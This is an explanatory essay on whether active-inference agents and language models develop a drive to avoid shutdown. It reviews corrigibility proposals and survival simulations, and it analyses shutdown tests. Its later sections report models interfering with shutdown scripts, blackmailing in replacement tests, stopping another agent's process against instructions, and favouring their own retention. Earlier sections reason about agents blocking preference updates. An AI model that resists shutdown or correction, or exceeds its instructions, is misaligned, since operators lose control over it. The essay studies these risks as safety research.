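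*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that AIXI's planning amounts to minimising expected free energy and that AIXI seeks power for its own sake as well as for the reward. They measure power as empowerment, roughly the number of distinguishable futures an agent can bring about by its actions. An agent that is switched off can bring about only one, so an agent that valued empowerment would have an intrinsic reason to avoid shutdown.

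Hayashi and Takahashi's version of empowerment is an estimate that falls short of the true value by a divergence. They show that this divergence shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and conclude that the agent maximises empowerment. But this shows only that the estimate becomes accurate. An agent could know exactly how little empowerment it has without trying to increase it.

Kiefer describes a narrower link, in which maximising empowerment resembles minimising expected free energy when all the available plans are equally risky. That condition doesn't hold for an agent with a preference about being on or off, because allowing a shutdown and blocking it carry different risks. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, goes further and attributes self-preservation to curiosity and empowerment together, but gives no derivation and admits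 that the underlying definition of agency has a weak formal basis.

Self-evidencing could also lead an agent to prefer running because its own records show that it has usually been running. Ordinary goal-seekers have no such bias towards what has usually happened to them.

### Would it resist being changed?

Operators often want to correct a system rather than switch it off for good. An active inference agent gathers evidence for its own model, which gives it some tendency to defend that model against change. But it also lowers its free energy by revising its beliefs when its predictions fail, so it has good reason to accept corrections to beliefs that don't fit the data.

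But suppose engineers want to change the satellite's preferences so that it produces radar images instead of photographs. The satellite evaluates the update using its current preferences, under which an hour without a photograph scores 2.2 nats worse than an hour with one. An update that ends its photography therefore scores as badly as a collision that does, and the satellite will block the update if it can.

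This is again an old argument about goal-seekers. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that one can build an agent that could modify itself at any time but never does. Gallow argues for the same bias towards keeping one's desires, using an agent that would certainly choose prize A if its desires changed but could choose either A or B if they stayed the same. The three possible outcomes are A with new desires, A with its present desires, and B with its present desires. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three, because two of the three outcomes require keeping them.

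Trevor Buteau, an independent researcher, thinks active inference adds a further restraint that should reassure us. *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (Buteau, 2026) considers an agent that can rewrite its own model and must decide whether to do so. Simulating its successor exactly would take all the computing power the agent runs on, so it has to extrapolate from what it is like now. The more the successor's way of perceiving differs from its own, the less the agent knows about what the successor would observe. Buteau derives a minimum penalty for this uncertainty that grows with the square of the change, so doubling a small change quadruples the minimum. If the agent keeps changing in one direction, the total penalty grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps.

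Changing the agent's preferences has a different drawback, which also applies to the satellite. The successor would aim at outcomes that the present agent doesn't want. Buteau concludes that an aligned agent would improve itself slowly and tend to stay aligned. The agent would be less cautious if it expected to fail badly as it is, since a drastic change might then be its best chance.

Buteau checked the formulas on small simulated agents with 28 to 1,738 parameters. The penalty for changing perception rose with almost exactly the square of the distance, as predicted, and changes to preferences carried by far the largest risk. But Buteau only measured these penalties and didn't test whether an agent given a choice of successors would avoid the drastic ones, which the paper lists as future work.

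The sign of the first cost is also a problem. Suppose the successor could turn out in two equally likely ways, which would give different readings in the same situation. The next reading would then reveal which successor the agent has become, providing 0.7 nats of information. Buteau counts these 0.7 nats as extra ambiguity, but also treats the agent's model as part of the hidden state. In the standard formula, learning about a hidden state is information gain, which makes a plan more attractive. Under that interpretation, the agent would be curious about what it might become. The cost of changing preferences doesn't depend on this term, so the problem doesn't affect that half of the argument.

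Even if Buteau is right on both counts, the same restraint would keep a badly aligned agent from making itself better aligned. Buteau accepts that such an agent needs correction from outside, which the theorems don't cover. But an agent that can foresee and block an update has to compare the same two futures as one deciding whether to rewrite itself, so whatever keeps an aligned agent aligned would also give a misaligned one a reason to resist its engineers.

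### Designing for a switch that works

If a preference for obedience is simply added to an agent's other preferences, they can outweigh it, as the example of the identity belief showed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result for ordinary reward-maximisers, that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every situation of a broad class. It proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the agent consults the one for its task only after the ones for safety. Expected free energy isn't a reward function, but it also adds everything into one number, and designers could impose a similar order on it.

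Conitzer proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal and putting it out of reach. The agent works inside a deliberately weak enclosure, with a shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger enclosure around both. Any ability that would worry the designers should also let the agent escape the weak enclosure. For example, visiting a particular public web page could open that enclosure, so an agent that gained free access to the internet would use that access to switch itself off. Until then, the agent pursues a secondary goal, such as answering questions.

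This fits active inference well. If no available plan leads to "off", a strong preference for "off" adds the same amount to every plan's expected free energy and cancels out of the softmax, so the agent's other preferences determine what it does. But curiosity can delay the shutdown. Preferring "off" with probability 0.9 favors pressing the button by 2.2 nats once the agent can press it. If the agent still has ten yes-or-no questions to settle, curiosity favors waiting by 6.9 nats, and the agent stays on 99% of the time. Conitzer's proposal requires a quick shutdown, so an agent of this kind would need its curiosity turned down.

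*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way the plan could backfire. An agent trained to seek shutdown may come to value the steps that lead to it, and then stay on to keep taking them. Conitzer raises further worries, including that the agent might choose a destructive way to make sure it stays off, and that people might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure and restarting the agent.

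Thornley's own proposal is to give up Completeness. The agent would have preferences between lives of the same length, such as one with more photographs over one with fewer, but none between lives of different lengths. It would then have no reason to give up anything to make its life longer or shorter. This matters because a softmax agent that is wholly neutral about the button prevents, leaves or causes a press with equal probability. If tampering scores even half a nat worse than leaving the button alone, then at $\gamma = 16$ the agent leaves it alone 99.9% of the time.

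Thorstad reports an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents along these lines. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the game longer. They learned to choose between the lengths almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they got. Thorstad thinks this makes the agents give up too many coins. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, such an agent still plays the short one half the time and averages about 50 coins.

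A standard active inference agent can't have Thornley's preferences, because its scores rank every plan against every other, whatever their lengths. Its designers could get around this by having it score plans as if nothing it did could affect when it will shut down. That amounts to giving it a false belief about its off switch. Since an active inference agent revises beliefs that don't fit what it observes, the designers would have to exempt this one from learning.

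## Do agents built to minimise free energy strive to survive?

Researchers have built many small agents that stay alive in simulated worlds. The agents' equations show whether their survival behaviour comes from reducing free energy or from something the designers added.

An early attempt to produce such behaviour from low surprise alone used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In 2021 Glen Berseth and colleagues described agents rewarded only for reaching states that were probable given the states they had already visited. The agents learned to keep a Tetris board clear and to stop a simulated humanoid from falling over, without a specific reward for either.

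Berseth and colleagues chose unstable worlds, so the survival-like behaviour depended on the world as well as on the reward. In Tetris, blocks pile up in arrangements the player has never seen unless the player acts sensibly, so keeping the board familiar takes work. In a world that stays calm by itself, the same reward would favour doing nothing, as in the dark room.

### Three needs and a penalty

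In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, a Cape Town group (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about a built agent. They describe a program that has to meet three separate needs in a simulated world to stay "alive". They say it has "skin in the game" because it "moves toward its own oblivion" if it wrongly infers how to meet them.

The program literally has a Markov blanket. One part simulates the world and the agent's body. The part that makes decisions receives only a limited set of observations from the simulation and sends back only an action, so it has to infer how hungry the body is.

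The agent also treats its needs separately. Solms and colleagues explain why with the example of an animal in a burning building, whose need to avoid overheating and need to avoid suffocation each score 8 out of 10. If the animal added these into a total of 16 out of 20, it could lower the total by moving away from the flames and still suffocate. The agent compares plans by a single number, their expected free energy, but it calculates that number from a model in which each need has to be met separately. At any moment, it gives priority to the need that, if met, would most increase its confidence that it will survive.

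The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of the architecture in a foraging task. The agent lives on a ten-by-ten grid with one square each for food, water and sleep. These squares move with the season, which has a 5% chance of changing at each step. The agent can't see the season unless it climbs a hill in the middle of the grid, and it has to learn where each resource is in each season.

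An empty square scores −1. A square with food scores the number of steps since the agent last ate, and water and sleep work the same way. If the agent goes 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep, every outcome scores −500 and the trial ends.

The penalty matters because the other scores give the agent little reason to stay well fed. Over 100 steps, an agent that eats every 5 steps gets 20 meals worth 5 points each, and one that eats every 20 steps gets 5 meals worth 20 points each. Both earn 100 points from food, although the second is always close to starving.

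Hodson and colleagues compared four planning methods. The first was Sophisticated Inference, the tree-searching form of active inference described earlier. The second was their own method, Sophisticated Learning, which also works out how each possible future would change what the agent knows about its world. For example, an agent that has just found food may climb the hill to see the current season and so learn in which season that square has food. The other two were Bayesian reinforcement learning agents, one with a bonus for exploring. Each agent had 120 trials of at most 100 steps, and the researchers repeated this up to 2,000 times.

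| Method | Estimated average survival by trial 20, in steps | Estimated average survival at trial 40, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated Learning | 27.4 | 40.8 |
| Sophisticated Inference | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| The same with an exploration bonus | 24.9 | 27.6 |

Both active inference methods eventually did much better than reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning agents had the same needs and also looked for food. The aim of surviving came from the scores, and active inference made the agents better at learning how to survive. When Hodson and colleagues told the agents in advance where everything was, reinforcement learning did better than Sophisticated Inference, probably because the Sophisticated Inference agents spent more time on the hill seeking information.

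The agents' caution also depended on whether a wrong guess threatened to kill them. When Hodson and colleagues relaxed the limits to 30 steps, which removed that threat, all the agents at first ignored the hill and guessed the season.

### Does the agent have a stake in its own existence?

When one of Hodson and colleagues' agents "dies", the trial ends and the next one begins. The agent keeps everything it has learned and loses only the rest of that trial. Nothing in the program decays in the meantime either, so the agent isn't precarious in the way a bacterium is.

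The experimenters also end every successful trial after 100 steps. This is the nearest thing in the task to an operator switching the agent off, but the agent can't resist it. Its model covers its position, its three needs and the season, but not the end of the trial. Solms and colleagues don't describe an off switch in their version either.

A penalty for starving wouldn't necessarily make such an agent resist an off switch. Suppose the designers added a switch that stopped all three needs from growing, and scored being off at zero. An agent that knew where to find food, water and sleep would prefer to stay on, since foraging would score more than zero. An agent about to starve, with nothing in reach, would switch itself off to avoid the −500 penalty. If its needs kept growing while it was off, being off would lead to the penalty, so it would have a reason to resist.

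Solms and colleagues expect critics to object that the agent only follows a reward its designers programmed. They reply that evolution programmed human preferences too, and that nobody should expect behaviour to arise without a cause. This is a good answer to the claim that a programmed drive can't be real, but it doesn't help derive the drive from the free-energy principle, because the designers gave the agent its drive, as natural selection did for animals.

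Solms and colleagues also propose a test, which they have not yet run. Animals such as zebrafish return to places where they have received drugs like cocaine, which feel good but meet no bodily need. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would return to a place where signals used to mean that a need was about to be met, even after the signals had become false. They predict it would leave only when its real needs outweighed the false signals.

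They intend the test as evidence about feeling, and say that the mechanism matters more than the result. The prediction also bears on survival, because the agent pursues what it infers will relieve its needs, and misleading signals can therefore lead it to its death, as they can a human addict. Like the robot that jams its battery gauge, the agent protects its survival only to the extent that its observations track that survival.

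### Agents that only want options

Maximum-occupancy agents come closer to having a survival drive that nobody programmed, although they don't minimise free energy. Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues at Pompeu Fabra University designed them to have no preferred outcomes and to seek only the greatest variety of future actions and states.

In the simplest version, only the variety of actions counts. The value of a living state $s$ is then

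$$V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} \exp\Big(\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big), \qquad V(\text{dead}) = 0,$$

where $a$ runs over the available actions, $s'$ is the next state and $\delta$ discounts the future. A dead agent has only one "action", staying where it is, so its future has no variety and no value.

Suppose an agent always has five actions and never runs out of energy. With $\delta = 0.99$, the value of being alive is $\ln 5 / 0.01$, or about 161 nats. If a sixth action would kill it, the agent is about $10^{69}$ times less likely to take that action than any of the others, even though it has no preference for being alive.

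The same formula predicts how this agent would respond to an off switch. Suppose someone offers it a single ten-step pause, after which it can carry on as before. The pause is worth about 15 nats less than an ordinary action, so the agent would be about four million times less likely to choose it. Promising that a replacement would carry on exploring wouldn't help, because the formula counts only the agent's own actions. Survival is a means to variety for this agent, but in the replacement test it would behave like an agent that values survival for its own sake.

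All of this depends on treating death as a state in which the agent has no options. Kiefer therefore objects that a more realistic death, in which the body falls apart, would attract these agents.

If the variety of states counts as much as the variety of actions, and the living agent's moves have predictable results, each step of life contributes $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats. A corpse that at each step fell at random into any of six arrangements, far fewer than a real corpse has, would contribute $\ln 6$, or 1.8 nats, so the agent would do better to die.

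Moreno-Bote's experiments mostly avoid this result by counting only actions, since a dead agent doesn't act. But the designers must first decide which changes count as the agent's actions. Kiefer argues that this division into actions and states is a built-in boundary between agent and environment, in effect "a sense of self", and that the agent's apparent survival instinct depends on it. He compares it to the constraint in active inference that an agent must keep gathering evidence for its model. The comparison is reasonable, but in both kinds of program the designers set the boundary in advance, and nothing the agent does changes it.

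### What does dying cost?

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) tests the two kinds of agent in the same five-by-five grid, which has a food source in each of two opposite corners. The sources fill and empty at random, and an agent can tell whether one is full only by standing on it. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal provides 15, and an agent can store up to 30. An agent that runs out of energy can never move again.

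The active inference agent preferred all positions and energy levels equally, except for zero energy, which meant death and had a preferred probability of one in a million. Its only preference was therefore to avoid death. The maximum-occupancy agent had no preferences, but its value for zero energy was zero.

Both agents behaved in ways that helped them survive. The maximum-occupancy agent wandered freely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. The active inference agent's lifespan depended on $\gamma$, the number that controls how reliably it chooses the best plan, as in the earlier examples. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it explored most of the grid and survived for 539 steps on average. At $\gamma = 10$ it survived for 4,883 steps and spent 99.8% of its time at a single food source.

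At $\gamma = 0.8$ the two agents lived about equally long, but the maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. The maximum-occupancy agent spent 26% of its time on a food source, compared with 41% for the active inference agent. A third kind of agent, which sought empowerment, also settled near one source, though it could plan only five steps ahead.

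Judged by survival alone, the active inference agent with a high $\gamma$ clearly does best. It stays by its food much as someone who wanted only to survive would stay in Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room. But its designers gave it no other goal, and its behaviour changed a great deal when they changed how the program handled death.

The program has to assign a total expected free energy to permanent death. If being dead has a preferred probability of one in a million, each step spent dead adds 13.8 nats. With later steps discounted as before, the total is 1,382 nats. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also tried two lower totals.

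| Total cost of being dead, in nats | Preferred probability of death that this implies | Behaviour at low to moderate $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (as good as any other state) | Erratic, and rates being nearly dead above being well fed |
| 100 | 0.37 | Survives and explores |
| 1,382 | 0.000001 | Survives much longer, but explores little |

They used 100 in their main experiments because it let the agent both survive and explore. The most surprising result is in the first row, where the total was zero and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe the agent as "rewarded for starving". The agent still preferred not to run out of energy, but this preference counted only at the moment of death. A living agent keeps adding to its total whenever it is uncertain about the food, while a dead one adds nothing, which is probably why the agent came to favour low energy.

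This is the same mistake as in the earlier example of the satellite that stops counting at the moment of a collision, but here it occurs in a working program. The designers gave the agent a very strong preference against death, yet it still favoured dying because they had left out what comes after death. At high values of $\gamma$, the penalty made almost no difference to what the agent did.

### Playing for points

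An active inference agent can be useful without any preference about survival. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built at the AI company VERSES, that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen. The system represents each game as a set of objects and learns how they move and affect one another. After 10,000 steps of a game called Hunt, it had collected 206 points on average, while two leading reinforcement learning systems had collected 4 and 6.

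AXIOM chooses the plan with the best combination of expected points and expected information about how the game works. Its only preference is for points, and the formula it uses to compare plans has no term for whether the program keeps running. If a game deducts points when a ball hits the bottom of the screen, AXIOM learns to keep the ball up only because dropping it lowers the score.

AXIOM's curiosity sometimes works against self-protection. Removing the information term lowered its average total from 27 points to 8 in Bounce, but raised it from −68 to −7 in Cross. Heins and colleagues explain that the term can draw AXIOM towards states that are informative but lose it points. A curious agent has a reason to stay on, because it learns nothing while off, but its curiosity about a danger can also lead it into that danger.

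Wanting points doesn't always give an agent a reason to keep playing. AXIOM's average total score was negative in four of the ten games. An agent that expected a negative score, cared only about points and counted being switched off as zero points would do better to switch itself off than to play.

VERSES has also published a much more ambitious account of intelligent machines in the white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2022. The paper defines intelligence as the capacity of systems "to generate evidence for their own existence". It says an intelligent agent ought to produce sensory data consistent with its preferred exchanges with the world, "and thus with its own continued existence". Preferences describe "the kind of thing I am" and score each outcome by how likely it is to happen to something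 of that kind. Some are precise, such as not being eaten, and others are loose, such as having coffee rather than tea in the morning.

An engineer who followed this literally might give every machine a preference for continuing to exist. But the white paper applies the same account to anything that exists, and suggests that even the inside of a rock "knows" that its surroundings are below the melting point of rock. It also treats Bayesian reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has a precise preference for reward and hardly any others. AXIOM is close to that special case. By this definition, it is the "kind of thing" that scores points, and it can gather evidence for being one without a preference for staying in operation.

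Heins and Tschantz worked on both the white paper and AXIOM, so the difference between the two isn't a disagreement between rival groups. Friston and colleagues say that active inference doesn't specify how a particular system should maximise the evidence for its model, so the engineers were free to leave survival out, as they did.

### An experiment with an off switch

None of these studies gave an agent an off switch that it could foresee and act on. Starvation is a poor substitute, because the designers always either penalised it or made it end all the agent's options. To find out whether active inference itself makes agents resist shutdown, researchers would need to add such a switch and vary the agents' preferences about it.

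Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid would be a convenient place to start. A signal could warn the agent that an operator will turn it off in ten steps, and a lever in one of the empty corners could cancel the shutdown. Being off should be a lasting state in the agent's model, so that the agent doesn't favour it just because the calculation stops there. Being off should also use no energy, so that avoiding starvation can't explain why the agent moves to the lever. The program already handles about 94,000 combinations of position, energy and belief, and a switch with three settings (no warning, warning and off) would roughly triple that.

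Different groups of agents would then prefer being on, prefer being off, be indifferent, or have no preference about it at all. If the designers' preferences explain everything, the agents that prefer being on should go to the lever and those that prefer being off should leave it alone.

Curiosity would complicate the results for the other two groups. The food sources on this grid keep changing, so there is always something to learn by staying on. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with food that never runs out and nothing else to discover. If agents with no preference about being on still went out of their way to pull the lever in that version, something other than preferences or curiosity would be making them persist. Maximum-occupancy agents would be a useful check on the set-up, since by their formula they should head for the lever in either version.

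Agents that learn their preferences from their own history would also be worth including, because they are the agents in which self-evidencing is most likely to produce a drive to persist that nobody programmed.

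## Do language models that avoid shutdown show this drive?

Researchers have tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, interfere with an off switch, and some models did so in most of their runs. Nobody designed these models using active inference, so the free-energy principle can explain their behavior only if it covers anything that lasts.

### What a language model minimises

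Developers first train a language model to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This average surprisal can make the model look self-evidencing, but it is the surprisal of text, nearly all of which people wrote. Suppose one text contains "The engineers switched the model off", and the model at first gives the last word a probability of 0.5, which is a surprisal of 0.69 nats. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the surprisal falls to 0.11. The model now predicts the shutdown better, and nothing in the formula makes a shutdown worse than any other subject.

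$L$ doesn't include any of the model's own states, such as the contents of its memory, the voltages in its chips or whether the computer is on. At this stage the model also can't change the text it receives, so it can only revise its predictions. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks approve of. This can give a model something like goals, but the reward needn't depend on whether the model keeps running.

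A model's activity doesn't keep it in existence either. Its makers store the parameters, pay for the electricity and replace broken chips, so it isn't precarious in the way an organism is. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues from this difference that language models have no intrinsic motivation to preserve themselves. Organisms have evolved internal stand-ins for natural selection, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, whereas language models produce outputs for people and take their goals from users' prompts. Shea and Seth take a similar view of present-day machines.

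Heylighen also thinks that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. Most people value staying alive, so a model could pick up that value in the same way, even without a body to protect. He separately argues that no physical computer could evaluate a complete utility function for the real world, and that this rules out the idea that almost any goal would lead an agent to try to survive. But an agent doesn't have to rank every possible future to recognize that a shutdown would stop it from submitting its answers.

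### When continued use depends on behaviour

The case for self-evidencing is stronger for an agent that runs for a long time with memory and tools. Suppose a company puts a language model in charge of ordering inventory for a year. The agent keeps notes on suppliers, rereads them each morning and places orders. If the shelves are empty too often, the company will shut it down.

This agent's actions do affect whether it continues. The text it uses to predict what comes next also includes its own notes. If the notes describe a careful stock manager, the agent will probably keep writing and acting like one, and each day's notes will add to the evidence for that description. This loop is much closer than anything in training to Hohwy's idea of a model that produces its own evidence.

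The loop maintains a pattern of behaviour, though, and that pattern may include stopping. If the notes describe a manager who will hand over to a successor on 31 December, a smooth handover would be the least surprising thing for the agent to do on that date. The company's threat to cancel gives the agent a reason to do the job well only if the agent already has a goal that cancellation would frustrate.

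*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents could die. The researchers told them to fetch treasure from the north. When the route was safe, nearly all the models complied every time. When it crossed a lethal poison zone, compliance fell to 33.3% for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It stayed at 100% for three larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

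The smaller models turned back as though survival mattered more than the task. But they may have been interpreting the instruction sensibly, since an agent that dies on the way can't bring back treasure. The scene also resembles many adventure stories and games in which characters avoid poison. The more capable models walked into the poison every time, which would be odd if everything that persists had a drive to survive.

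### What the shutdown tests measured

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published the best-known tests in 2025 and revised them in 2026. The models worked through a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, they received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The researchers counted how often a model interfered with the shutdown mechanism. According to Mao's *Existential Indifference* (2026), the researchers ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models.

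Results varied greatly between models and wordings. Chin reports that in early trials OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't mention allowing it, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow it. Palisade later made the instruction stricter by stating that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. This mostly reduced interference, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives an increase in xAI's Grok 4's interference rate from 93% to 97%. Chin puts Grok 4's rate under the stricter wording at about 90%.

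Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test, run mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter measure, counting anything other than immediately going ahead with the shutdown as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around the system or tried to save its work. Gemini failed to comply in 93% of runs without advance warning, in 16% when told beforehand to allow a shutdown, and in none of 1,000 runs when told clearly that the shutdown took priority. Given the same clear instruction, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

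In a small replication published by BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, o4-mini interfered in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own tests. With wording modelled on Google's, it never interfered. Seeing no interference in 100 runs is weaker evidence than seeing none in 1,000. A model that interferes 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of never doing so in 100 runs, and a model that interferes 0.3% of the time has about the same chance in 1,000 runs.

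The newest results concern two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October 2026, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported on tests of V4.1 Flash by the Beijing group Fangcun AI. The model interfered with its shutdown in 39% of tests when it was only warned that it would be shut down, and in 2% when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In November, the consultancy Concordia AI published an assessment of the larger V4 Pro. K-News' *DeepSeek пыталась сорвать свое отключение в 40% тестов* (2026) reports that this model tried to disrupt its shutdown in 40% of tests, and in 12% with additional safeguards. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that the company agreed not to review, change or block the findings.

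| Model | First condition | Rate | Second condition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No instruction about shutdown | 79% | Told to allow it | 7% |
| Grok 4 | Original wording | 93% | Stricter wording | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (harsher measure) | Told to allow it | 16% | Told that it comes first | 0% |
| o4-mini (replication) | Told to allow it | 15% | Told that it comes first | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Bare warning | 39% | Told to allow it | 2% |
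| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No added safeguards | 40% | Added safeguards | 12% |

The tests differ too much to compare across rows, but within every row except Grok 4's, a change by the operator removed most of the interference. It is less clear how any of these models would behave in ordinary use. Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which could make a model behave better than usual or treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle.

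In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence in favour, but with serious gaps in its validity. The rating isn't an estimate of how likely the behaviour is.

### Finishing the task or misunderstanding the instructions

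Palisade favours the explanation that reinforcement learning has taught some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions carefully. Training on maths and coding often rewards only the right final answer, so a model that gets round an obstacle gets the same reward as one that never met it. The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* quotes Palisade's observation that models often report that they acted to complete their tasks. Models may be wrong about their own reasons, but two other results are consistent with these reports.

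In Google's control experiment, the shutdown instruction arrived only after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied in every run. An agent that valued running for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. In Fangcun's experiment, nothing threatened V4.1 Flash itself. During a long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it. Fangcun's researchers concluded that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

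Google DeepMind attributes the behavior more to ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the model both to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from solving them, without saying which mattered more. In 89% of the runs where Gemini was told to allow a shutdown and didn't, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, which supports this explanation. The team also told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. All three still complied every time, as long as the priority was clear.

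Ambiguity can't easily explain the behaviour of Grok 4, which interfered with shutdown about nine times in ten or more even after Palisade explicitly stated the priority. A team at Google tested Palisade's clarified wording in their own set-up and found it less effective than their own wording, so some of the remaining resistance may depend on details of phrasing. That would make the models unreliable, but it wouldn't show that they value survival.

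Commenters on Google's post disagreed about what the clear instruction had done. One argued that the models had reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal, and that the instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. On that view, the tests did find instrumental self-preservation, though explicit orders can still override it. One of the investigators replied that a model may protect a task it has been given without having any general tendency to keep itself running. Both agree that the models were protecting the task, and neither explanation requires an intrinsic drive.

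### Learning from human writing

A language model that tries to avoid shutdown in a test may be continuing a familiar story. People have written a great deal about not wanting to die, and a fair amount about machines that don't want to die. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, recalls the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which pleads and bargains as an astronaut disconnects it. A model trained to predict text has to learn how such scenes continue.

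In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter argues that tales of machines with a will to survive teach us more about ourselves than about language models. Her first example is a popular story that GPT-4 decided by itself to hire a human and trick him into solving a puzzle for it, which she calls "wildly misleading". Exaggerated retellings are a good reason to check what researchers actually set up, but they don't refute results like Palisade's, which are based on large counts and an experiment that others have partly repeated. The stories also become training data, so a tale that began as a human fear could affect what a later model does.

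Several experiments suggest that text alone can produce or remove this behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on short written answers in which an AI system treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In one answer, the system is asked whether it is alive and says that it isn't biologically alive, but that a shutdown would lose its accumulated context and unfinished work. When the researchers tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios of up to eight turns, the self-preserving arguments carried over. Nothing threatened the models during training, and their survival never depended on their answers.

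Training text can also reduce self-preserving behavior. Chin describes research at Anthropic in which training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut its rate of blackmail in a simulated replacement test from 65% to 19%. Later Claude models score at or near zero on the same test.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes self-preserving language to "the statistical weight of human survival discourse". Longer prompts increased such language in 10 of 12 models, which fits the idea that a more detailed scene makes the familiar continuation more likely. However, the experiment measured only what the models wrote, and a model that writes about survival may not act to preserve itself.

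In research at the University of California, models acted to preserve other models (Fortune, 2026). Self-preservation doesn't explain this result, but imitation also helps here. The researchers suggest that the models may be following patterns in human data, since people protect their families and sometimes strangers.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the delivery robot replacement test described earlier. They asked 23 models to choose between keeping a deployed system and installing a slightly better one. Each model saw the same figures twice, once as the deployed system and once as its proposed successor. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when in the old system's role, and installing the new system when in the new system's role.

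The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and most models exceeded 40%. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25%, but it would also argue against its own role 25% of the time. The models hardly ever did that, so they favoured whichever side they had been given.

This bias is probably not a preference for surviving. The model is the same in both roles, and one sentence in the prompt decides which system counts as "itself". A lawyer who argues for whichever client hires them shows a similar pattern. Extra reasoning also reduced the bias, from 69.8% to 37.9% in one OpenAI model. If the model had worked out that survival serves its goals, more reasoning should have increased the bias. The bias also fell when Migliarini and colleagues described the successor as a continuation of the model. If these models are protecting anything, it seems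 to be an identity described in words more than a running process.

### When a means becomes an end

Training could also turn survival from a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how this can happen when developers infer a reward function from people's choices. People often choose something because of what it will lead to, but a standard learning method assumes they like the thing itself, and so rewards the means.

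The mathematical example has three states, which we can picture as waiting, working and finishing. Suppose an assistant waits 100 steps on average for a job, spends one step working for a reward of −1 and one step finishing for a reward of 20, then waits again. A full cycle averages 102 steps and has a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose people rate working highly because a result is on its way, and the learned reward gives each step of work +1 instead. Under this faulty reward, an assistant that finishes its jobs averages about 0.21 per step, and one that works forever without finishing averages 1. Training would favour the second assistant, although its true reward is −1 per step.

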